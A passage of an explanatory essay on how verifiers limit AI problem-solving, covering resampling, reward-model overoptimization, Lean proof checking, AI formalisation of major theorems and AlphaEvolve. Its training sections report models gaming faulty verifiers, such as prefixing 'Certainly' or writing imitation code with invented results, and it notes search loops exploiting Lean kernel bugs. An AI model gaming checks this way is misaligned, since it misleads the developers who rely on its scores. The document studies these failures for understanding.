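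Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in programming. They used the short test suites of two benchmarks as the verifier and much longer suites as the standard of correctness. Among programs that passed the short suite, those by weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, many of these models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts.

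They then gave each right program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one the checker accepted. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and with a heavy enough penalty it could be zero. The system doesn't know how hard its problem is, and a run of rejections suggests that it is hard, so an answer accepted after many rejections is more likely to be wrong. If p were fixed, an accepted answer would be as likely to be right on the hundredth attempt as on the first.

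Suppose a problem is equally likely to have p = 0.2 or p = 0.01, with the same verifier as before. An answer accepted on the first attempt is right 69% of the time. After ten rejections, the problem is about seven times as likely to have p = 0.01 as p = 0.2, and an answer accepted on the eleventh attempt is right only 39% of the time. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop before the eleventh attempt.

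Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are harder for a verifier to catch. Iyengar found that, on three programming benchmarks, f rises with the model's ability. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key whose f rose from 32% to 83% as the models it checked improved. At 83%, it accepts wrong answers nearly as often as right ones. Because f depends on the model being checked as well as the verifier, a rate measured on last year's model may be much too low for this year's.

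### Checking the same answers again

If one check leaves too many wrong answers, the survivors can be checked again. Whether this works depends on whether the checks' errors are independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that if they are, each round multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, where t is the chance that a right answer passes and f is the chance that a wrong one does. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the factor is 19, so a 1% share of right answers becomes about 16% after one round, 78% after two and 99% after three. The three rounds also throw away 14% of the right answers, which is usually an acceptable loss.

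Independence here means that a wrong answer that passed the first check is no more likely than any other wrong answer to pass the second. Suppose instead that the errors are systematic. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and always pass, 20 are wrong but always pass, and the verifier always rejects the rest. The first round leaves 120 answers, of which 83% are right, and every later round leaves the same 120. If the verifier also rejected 5% of right answers at random in each round, the share of right answers would fall with each round, to about 75% after ten.

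This verifier would do well in an audit because it accepts only 0.2% of wrong answers, compared with 5% for the independent verifier. It performs much better in the first round, but the independent verifier is ahead by the third. An average error rate is therefore not enough to predict how much repeated checking will help.

Real judges fall between these extremes, often closer to the systematic one. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fool at least six of eight language-model judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

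A majority vote among judges can even make accepted answers less likely to be right. Suppose each judge independently accepts a right answer with probability 0.9. One wrong answer in ten is plausible enough to pass each judge with probability 0.8, and the other wrong answers never pass. Moving from one judge to a majority of three raises the acceptance rate from 90% to 97.2% for right answers and from 8% to 8.96% for wrong ones. The rate for wrong answers grows by the larger factor, so the share of accepted answers that are right falls slightly. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the ceiling exactly when this happens. With real judges, it happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

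### Training on what the verifier accepts

So far the mix of attempts has stayed the same from round to round, but training changes it. In the systematic example, a model that learned to reproduce exactly the mix of answers that passed would be right 83% of the time from then on. But the answers that fool the verifier may be easier to learn. If the ratio of these wrong answers to right ones doubled each round, the share of right answers would fall from 83% to 71%, then 56%, then 38%. The developers would still see a perfect score, because every answer would pass.

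Random errors do much less harm in training than the precision formula suggests. At p = 0.01, 84% of the rewarded answers are wrong, but each right answer still earns a reward 95% of the time and each wrong one only 5% of the time. The wrongly rewarded answers have no shared pattern for the model to learn. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors scale the learning signal by t − f, the difference between those two rates, which is 0.9 here. In one study they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and the model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Other models are more fragile, and one collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

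In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in a verifier. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which are easy to check exactly, and deliberately added errors to the verifier. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the verifier instead made the systematic error of accepting any answer reasonably close to the true one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy stopped improving.

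They also planted faults that made the verifier accept anything containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", one model put it in front of mostly sound reasoning. According to Gupta and Joshi, that model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had started writing imitation computer code followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on how often the model already produces the rewarded pattern and on whether that pattern accompanies right or wrong answers.

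The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how training turned out. Accepting approximate answers on only one side of the correct value, which halved the accepted range, lowered the initial false positive rate but produced a worse final model. False negatives were much less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

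An exact check can help even if it takes too many resources to use at every step. Using one at every tenth step mostly fixed the levelling-off. Preventing the collapse required one at every second step, and even then the models usually kept the rewarded word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These faults were planted in a simple task, and models don't always exploit natural faults more as training continues. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run on programming problems with incomplete tests, in which the share of wrong programs that passed did not increase over 800 steps. The gaps in those tests inflated the training score but barely changed accuracy on a fuller set of tests. The most important factor seems to be whether the model can find a pattern that reliably fools the verifier and produce it consistently.

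### Searching for a high score

A search can keep looking for answers that a reward model scores more highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects the quality of the answers. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large reward model, the "gold" model, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

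They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the model's original distribution. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. Roughly, α reflects how fast optimisation helps at first, and β how soon the proxy's errors catch up with it. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the best of 10 answers gains 0.83, and the gain peaks at 1.00 with about 147 answers. By 60,000 it has fallen to 0.66. At about 24 million answers the system would do no better than submitting its first attempt.

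These constants are only an illustration, but the shape of the curve has been tested. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the fall. Using a larger model to write the answers barely changed where the fall began.

The fall in the gold score is evidence of systematic error. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores would still improve the gold score on average. If the noise and the gold score had equal variance, half of the apparent gain would be real, however strongly the search selected for the proxy score. A fall requires some other kind of error, such as proxy scores that become more inflated as answers become stranger.

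The reinforcement-learning formula has turned out to apply more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean law. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

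√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the search may use. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, more searching cannot help without more data. For best-of-N, this means that the useful number of answers grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Adding data raises the limit slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the law over that range with a much larger gold model than Gao's, and the law closely fitted the peak gains. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Both studies used a model as the gold standard, so neither shows where the peak would be if people were the judges.

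### Checking partial answers

A verifier that can judge unfinished answers is much more useful than one that can judge only finished ones. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A generator writes 0s and 1s at random, and the only acceptable output is a string of 40 zeros. If the verifier can check only complete strings, the generator needs about a trillion of them on average, or 44 trillion symbols. If the verifier can check after each symbol whether the string could still become acceptable, the generator can discard each wrong symbol immediately and needs only about two tries per position, or 80 symbols in all.

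The paper applies the same idea to subset sum. With a perfect verifier of partial answers, finding the right subset of 40 numbers takes at most 80 questions, much like the earlier method of removing one number at a time. Subset sum is still hard, because the verifier must determine whether the remaining numbers can complete the total, and that problem is itself NP-complete. But the result shows how much a good verifier of partial answers would help if somebody could build one.

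In practice, people train such verifiers, and their errors build up over a long answer. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of good beginnings, independently at each of 40 steps, any particular right answer has only a 13% chance of passing them all. Accepting a dead end is also serious, because nothing the generator adds can turn it into a right answer. Botta and colleagues therefore let the model erase its last few symbols when the verifier rejects what it has written so far. With a trained verifier, this made a code model better and more efficient at writing test cases for Python functions.

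The same problem arises when researchers train a model to score well with a verifier of partial answers. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, rewording the answers removed 43% of the gain in reward, which suggests that much of the gain came from style.

### Learning only from rejections

Many verifiers are much more reliable when they reject an answer than when they accept one. A program that fails a correct test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this one-sided verifiability and measures it for a small language model. Depending on the benchmark, 21% to 65% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. When the model checked its own mathematics for errors, 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were 46% of those it accepted.

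Their method, NOPO, treats the correctness of accepted answers as unknown. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and training lowers the probability of the rejected ones. This effect fades once a rejected answer is less likely than it was under the original model. The update is also proportional to the share of attempts that were accepted, so if 4 of the 16 are accepted, it has a quarter of its full strength. If none are accepted, the method skips the problem, because training would push the model away from all its attempts without indicating a better direction, and the model might only fail in new ways.

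Averaged over five benchmarks, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose from 46.9% to 52.9%. Standard training, which rewards whatever passes, reached 48.9%. The results on one set of programming contests show what each method is good for:

| Share of problems with a right answer | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
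| Standard training | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO greatly improves coverage, but standard training is much better for someone who wants a single answer. To benefit from 512 attempts, a user has to find a correct one, and some wrong programs would pass the public tests used in training. NOPO therefore makes most sense where a slow but accurate check is available at the end.

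The method also needs a verifier that catches many errors. When the model checked its own mathematics, it flagged only about one in ten wrong answers. NOPO gained little in that setting, and with a larger model it did slightly worse than standard training.

Rejections can be unreliable too. Checkers that compare mathematics answers with a key usually err by rejecting correct answers, and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of rejected answers were correct. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tries to make rejections trustworthy for research proofs, where no key exists. Its system looks for errors in a proof at several levels of detail, but rejects the proof only if an independent check confirms an error. It also sets an explicit limit on how many valid proofs it may reject.

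## Theorem proving with an exact checker

If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, extra attempts can only help, even if the model rarely succeeds. Proof assistants come closer to this than any other verifier in wide use. The main remaining difficulty is making sure that they check the intended statement.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most recent AI work on formal proof uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. A tutorial for programmers, overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, begins with the theorem that 2 equals 2. With its proof filled in, it takes two lines:

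```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and statement, and the second gives the proof. The command `rfl`, short for reflexivity, uses the rule that everything equals itself. If someone changes the statement to 2 = 3, Lean rejects the proof. It accepts the same proof for 2 + 2 = 4 because it can calculate that the left side is 4.

Commands like `rfl` are called tactics, and each one runs a program that builds part of a complete proof, in which every step names the rule or earlier theorem it uses. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks each step against fixed rules. Suppose one step uses the theorem "if n is even, then n² is even" to conclude that 36 is even. The kernel confirms that the proof also establishes that 6 is even, and that putting 6 in place of n gives the claimed conclusion. Because the kernel rejects any faulty proof, the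 tactics can be long, badly written or the work of an AI.

A rejection from Lean is much less informative than an acceptance. For an arbitrary whole number n, Lean accepts `rfl` as a proof of n + 0 = n but rejects it for 0 + n = n, which is also true. Lean's definition of addition lets it simplify n + 0 directly to n, but proving 0 + n = n requires induction. So a theorem may be true even if Lean rejects a proof of it. A short test suite, by contrast, is more reliable when it rejects a program than when it accepts one.

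An accepted proof is only as trustworthy as its axioms, the statements it assumes without proof. A writer can leave a gap by typing `sorry`, and Lean then treats the missing part as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the check marks in Lean's editor can appear even when the proof uses an earlier result with such a gap. It recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms, and any others on the list require an explanation.

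*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows a tiny proof of the theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. Lean's logical definition of an operation on text gave an empty string where the compiled version gave a whole sentence. The company used this disagreement to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof relied on trusting the compiled program's result. The list of axioms showed this extra assumption immediately.

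The Lean manual recommends a tool named comparator for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof has exactly the same statement, including every definition behind it, and uses only the permitted axioms. It can also run the proof through several kernels written by different people.

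Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 the researcher Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. The developers say they pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). A search loop that found such a bug could use it to "prove" any statement.

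The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the bug could defeat comparator as well. An independent kernel, nanoda, did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Using more kernels therefore helps a great deal against accidents and somewhat less against a deliberate attack. Researchers are also trying to prove that the kernels are correct. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, proved parts of Lean's kernel correct and found another bug in the process.

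### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs, using Lean to verify them. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes the system. AlphaProof's design follows AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Lean determines whether a proof is complete, much as the rules of chess determine who has won a game.

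Few practice problems existed in Lean, so the team trained a language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language. This produced roughly 80 million Lean statements, since one problem can have many translations. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove these statements. At each step it proposed several tactics, and Lean applied them and returned whatever still needed proving. A neural network estimated which remaining goals were most promising, and the search concentrated on those.

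Lean checks a partial proof by confirming that each tactic is a legal step, but this doesn't show that the proof can be completed. AlphaProof relied on its network to recognise dead ends. The network's mistakes could waste computing time, but they could not make Lean accept a false proof.

Each verified proof or disproof became training data, which made the network better at finding more. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof kept training after seeing the problem. It generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, learned from the ones it could solve, and returned to the original. This works only because Lean can check proofs without an answer key, even for problems that nobody has solved before.

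In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Their score was equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the contest's hardest problem. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

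Translating the contest problems by hand was important because a correct proof of a mistranslated problem would have earned no credit, and in tests the automatic translator got only about 60% of problems right on its first attempt. Such errors mattered little in training, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite mathematical statement, and the system can learn from a correct proof of it.

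### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

By 2026, AI systems were formalising some of the longest proofs in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles repaired it in about a year with Richard Taylor's help and published the 129-page proof in 1995. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean version of a simplified form of that proof in 11 days.

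In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and sometimes commented on priorities, but wrote none of the mathematics. AI agents broke the goal into a tree of smaller statements, 29,511 of which ended up in the final proof. Lean checked each proof on the assumption that the statements directly below it in the tree were true, so an agent could build on another agent's statement before anyone had proved it. The finished proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

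In a tree like this, some of the smaller statements may be false. Lean will never accept a proof of a false statement, so the mistake can't reach the final theorem, but agents can waste days attempting the proof. They therefore reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. A mistaken review could only waste time, because Lean still checked every proof. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case was fine. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on the proof.

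After the last statement was proved, the team recompiled everything from source as a single project, and the build would have failed if the theorem had used any axiom beyond the standard three. Comparator confirmed that the statement was the intended one, and nanoda accepted the whole proof. Checking the proof takes no mathematical insight, but a clean build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, which most mathematicians don't have. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the proof, and that Anthropic had to lend him a larger one.

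The classification of finite simple groups is larger still. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the classification, each of them belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines.

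This work also tested how reliable the published proof was. Most of the errors it exposed were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But the team also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy, about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it in a different way.

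Human reviewers missed errors in one of the most important proofs of the twentieth century, but its conclusion was correct. Experts often believe a theorem for several reasons at once, including examples and connections to other results, so the theorem can still be true if one argument for it fails. A chain of reasoning from an AI system may have no such support.

Both projects started with theorems that humans had already proved. Their results show that AI can fill in an enormous number of missing details when an exact check is available. They are weaker evidence that AI can find new ideas, although Axiom's work did produce one new result in group theory.

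### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean can't tell whether a formal statement matches the theorem someone had in mind. Buzzard illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This reads "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ". The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the error is easy to miss. An AI system asked to settle it could "disprove Fermat's Last Theorem" in one line, and the kernel would be correct to accept the proof. It is just as easy to make the theorem trivially true by mistake. This would happen if the conditions accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 3, since no whole number satisfies both.

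An expert would catch either mistake in a statement this short. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement of this result is also short, at nine lines, and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. Many other statements are much longer once their definitions are included. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

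The classification of finite simple groups falls between these two. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. By mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups. Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's agents proved it.

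That argument covers only some of the possible mistakes. If a faulty definition had left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove. The proof's length is somewhat reassuring, because the agents followed the published argument through millions of lines, and a very loose definition would probably have allowed a shortcut.

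Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but is not the one readers would expect. Buzzard's Xena post reports that, for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code (about 13%), the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw that the paper came with verified code could easily assume that the code proved the main theorem.

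The 13% figure counts published code that doesn't cover the main result, though its statements may all be accurate. AlphaProof's 40% failure rate is for first automatic translations, which a team can review or discard. Neither figure measures how often a published formal statement differs from what its author intended. When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

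The available remedies mostly reduce how much a person has to read. Mathematicians can state a theorem using definitions from Mathlib, which experts have already reviewed, as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents used their own restricted definitions for many intermediate results, but these could not weaken the final theorem because its statement did not mention them. Larger shared libraries would extend this method to more subjects. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes such a library for algebraic geometry. Permanent labels link each formal result to the matching passage in a 7,500-page human reference work.

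It also helps to settle the statement before anyone starts on the proof, and to have someone other than the prover write it. Comparator rejects any submission that changes the agreed statement. Reviewers can also look for simple counterexamples. For example, trying zero would have exposed the faulty version of Fermat's theorem.

None of this helps when the original question is unclear. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some ambiguously worded. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website collecting them, had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Even a formal statement that captures Bloom's version exactly can't establish what Erdős meant.

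### How much the 2026 results depended on exact checking

In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved open problems at an unprecedented rate. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

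The results don't suggest that AI did well mainly on problems whose answers are unusually easy to check. Counterexamples are often quick to confirm, but among the top 300 problems they made up only about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's release, or 21%, were counterexamples. Most of the rest were general proofs, which a reader has to follow step by step.

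Many of these proofs appeared in ordinary prose before anyone formalised them. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's statement that the model found the arguments first, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the formal versions came afterwards. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost every result in the much larger October release. More than half of the papers in that release included no Lean code.

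The same change happened at the olympiad. AlphaProof needed Lean to solve three problems in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts that several models solved five of the six problems a year later. The leading models wrote their solutions in ordinary language, and evidently did not need exact checking while solving the problems, even though they outperformed AlphaProof.

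In other cases, formal checking was part of the discovery. A later DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled nine Erdős problems in 2026 with proofs that it fully formalised in Lean. Anthropic says that Claude wrote many of its recent results in Lean and prose at the same time, and that it seems to test its ideas with partial formal proofs, much as it would with a numerical experiment. Even when no Lean code is published, a model may have used Lean to check a few doubtful steps and then submitted only the prose.

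The form of the final answer also doesn't show how a model learned to find it. A model might write good proofs without a checker because it earlier trained on millions of exactly checked problems, or because it learned mostly from other models that grade prose proofs. The published results alone can't separate these possibilities. They show that models can make discoveries without an exact check on each new proof, but not that exact checks were unimportant in training.

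The benefits are clearer once a proof exists. By Buzzard's account, OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. That is under 1% of the roughly 400 papers without such code, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because few mathematicians had had time to read them closely. Careful reading can also miss errors. In a post that skybrian reproduces, Buzzard describes asking two AI models to explain some standard theory and reading through the explanation without noticing that one claim was false. A formalisation tool found the error the next day and produced an explicit counterexample.

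For the most important results, mathematicians have used both formal proof and human review. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Two of the company's mathematicians validated the paper, two outside experts examined it, and Claude also produced a formal proof. The formal proof settled whether the argument was correct, while the human readers could judge whether the result was new and explain why the argument worked.

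## Programs judged by tests and measured scores

Few programs come with a proof that they work. Programmers usually test a program by running it on a few inputs and looking at the outputs, and search loops that generate software rely on the same kind of check. Testing this way takes seconds and needs no mathematics, but it leaves most of the program's behaviour unexamined.

### Unit tests

A unit test runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a programmer wants a function that recognises leap years and writes three tests: 2024 is a leap year, 2023 isn't, and 2000 is. This Python function passes all of them:

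```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The expression `year % 4` gives the remainder after dividing by 4, so the function counts every fourth year as a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, though, a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The function therefore returns the correct result for 2000 but not for 1900 or 2100.

Each test is a partial specification that settles the answer for one year and allows any answer for the rest. Extra tests help only if they include a year the function gets wrong. There are three such years in every 400, so 100 years picked at random have about a 47% chance of missing them all. Someone who knows the calendar rule would try 1900 straight away, but someone who doesn't will probably make the same mistake in the tests as in the function.

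Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug fixes from open-source Python projects. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, each AI-written fix, or patch, must pass both tests that failed before the original fix and tests that already passed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function with a particular name, which a correct solution did not need to have, so many valid solutions failed with an import error.

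### Full specifications of software

A full formal specification covers every input. For the leap-year function, it could read:

is_leap(y) is true exactly when 4 divides y and 100 does not, or 400 divides y

A proof checker can confirm that a program meets this specification for all years. But the specification is the program in slightly different words, and anyone able to write it would not have written the faulty function. A common objection to formal verification is that stating exactly what code should do is often about as hard as writing the code, and that a mistake in the statement does just as much harm.

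The objection is weaker where an answer is easier to describe than to compute. For example, the whole-number square root of n is the whole number r for which r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². Fast methods for very large numbers are much longer than this definition, and the definition stays the same when someone rewrites the program to run faster. The effort of writing it also seems small if a search loop will check thousands of programs against it.

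Much everyday software is closer to the leap-year case. An online shop has rules for discounts, refunds and failed payments, many of which nobody has written down, and a complete list of them might be as long as the program. A specification of inputs and outputs also doesn't cover whether another programmer can understand the code and change it later. AI can draft specifications quickly, but a person still has to check that the draft matches what they meant, which is the bottleneck Lahiri describes.

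Sometimes an older program can serve as the specification. For instance, an engineer who wants a smaller circuit can require it to give the same outputs as the existing one, without having to write down what those outputs should be.

### How AlphaEvolve works

A score is more useful than a pass or fail when the aim is to do something as well as possible. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a search loop for such problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of joining 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a loop of four lines.

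The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is ordinary code that runs a program and scores the result. Here the score could be the number of lines, minus a penalty for each forbidden triangle or loop. AlphaEvolve keeps programs and their scores in a database. It puts some of the better programs in a prompt, along with any advice from the user. Language models then propose edits, and the evaluator runs and scores each new program.

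According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to a form of encryption, only the highest-ranked correct programs go back into the database before the next cycle starts. To keep the programs from all converging on one idea, AlphaEvolve can maintain several separate populations, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

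Searching among programs has an advantage over changing one line of the drawing at a time, because the best solution to the 50-point problem is very regular. A short program can generate it, while most mediocre drawings have no short description. For harder problems, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that themselves search for a good answer. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. A request to a language model takes far more time and computation than a check, but one request can produce a program that runs millions of checks.

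FunSearch, Google DeepMind's 2023 predecessor to AlphaEvolve, used the same idea on a smaller scale. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small language models. Scoring a program could take at most about 20 minutes on one processor. It still found new solutions to the cap set problem in combinatorics and better rules for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of samples, and can spend hours scoring a program.

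### What AlphaEvolve has found

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. It also reported an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. A computer can check this arrangement almost instantly by measuring the distances between all 175,528 pairs of spheres. The check proves that 593 spheres fit, but not that 593 is the maximum. Georgiev and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve looks for examples and does not prove limits that hold for every possible example.

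The announcement also covers more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved it on 20%. A scheduling rule it found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made one important calculation in Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's edits, the system has slightly improved its own components, but halving the training time would take about 69 successive 1% savings.

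AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. The change had to pass checks that the circuit still worked correctly before Google accepted it. Engineers can check the speed-ups in a similar way, by timing the new code and comparing its outputs with those of the old code.

By May 2026, customers and scientists were using the system for many other problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system reduced one type of error in DNA sequencing by 30%. It also reports that, for a power-grid problem, the system raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The post lists the system's most significant successes, so it can't show how often AlphaEvolve fails. Georgiev and colleagues, however, report all 67 problems they tried, including some where AlphaEvolve did worse than the published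 record.

Other teams have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and can do well with models that anyone can download. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the loop and the evaluator, although the two systems were not compared on equal computing budgets.

### Choosing what to score

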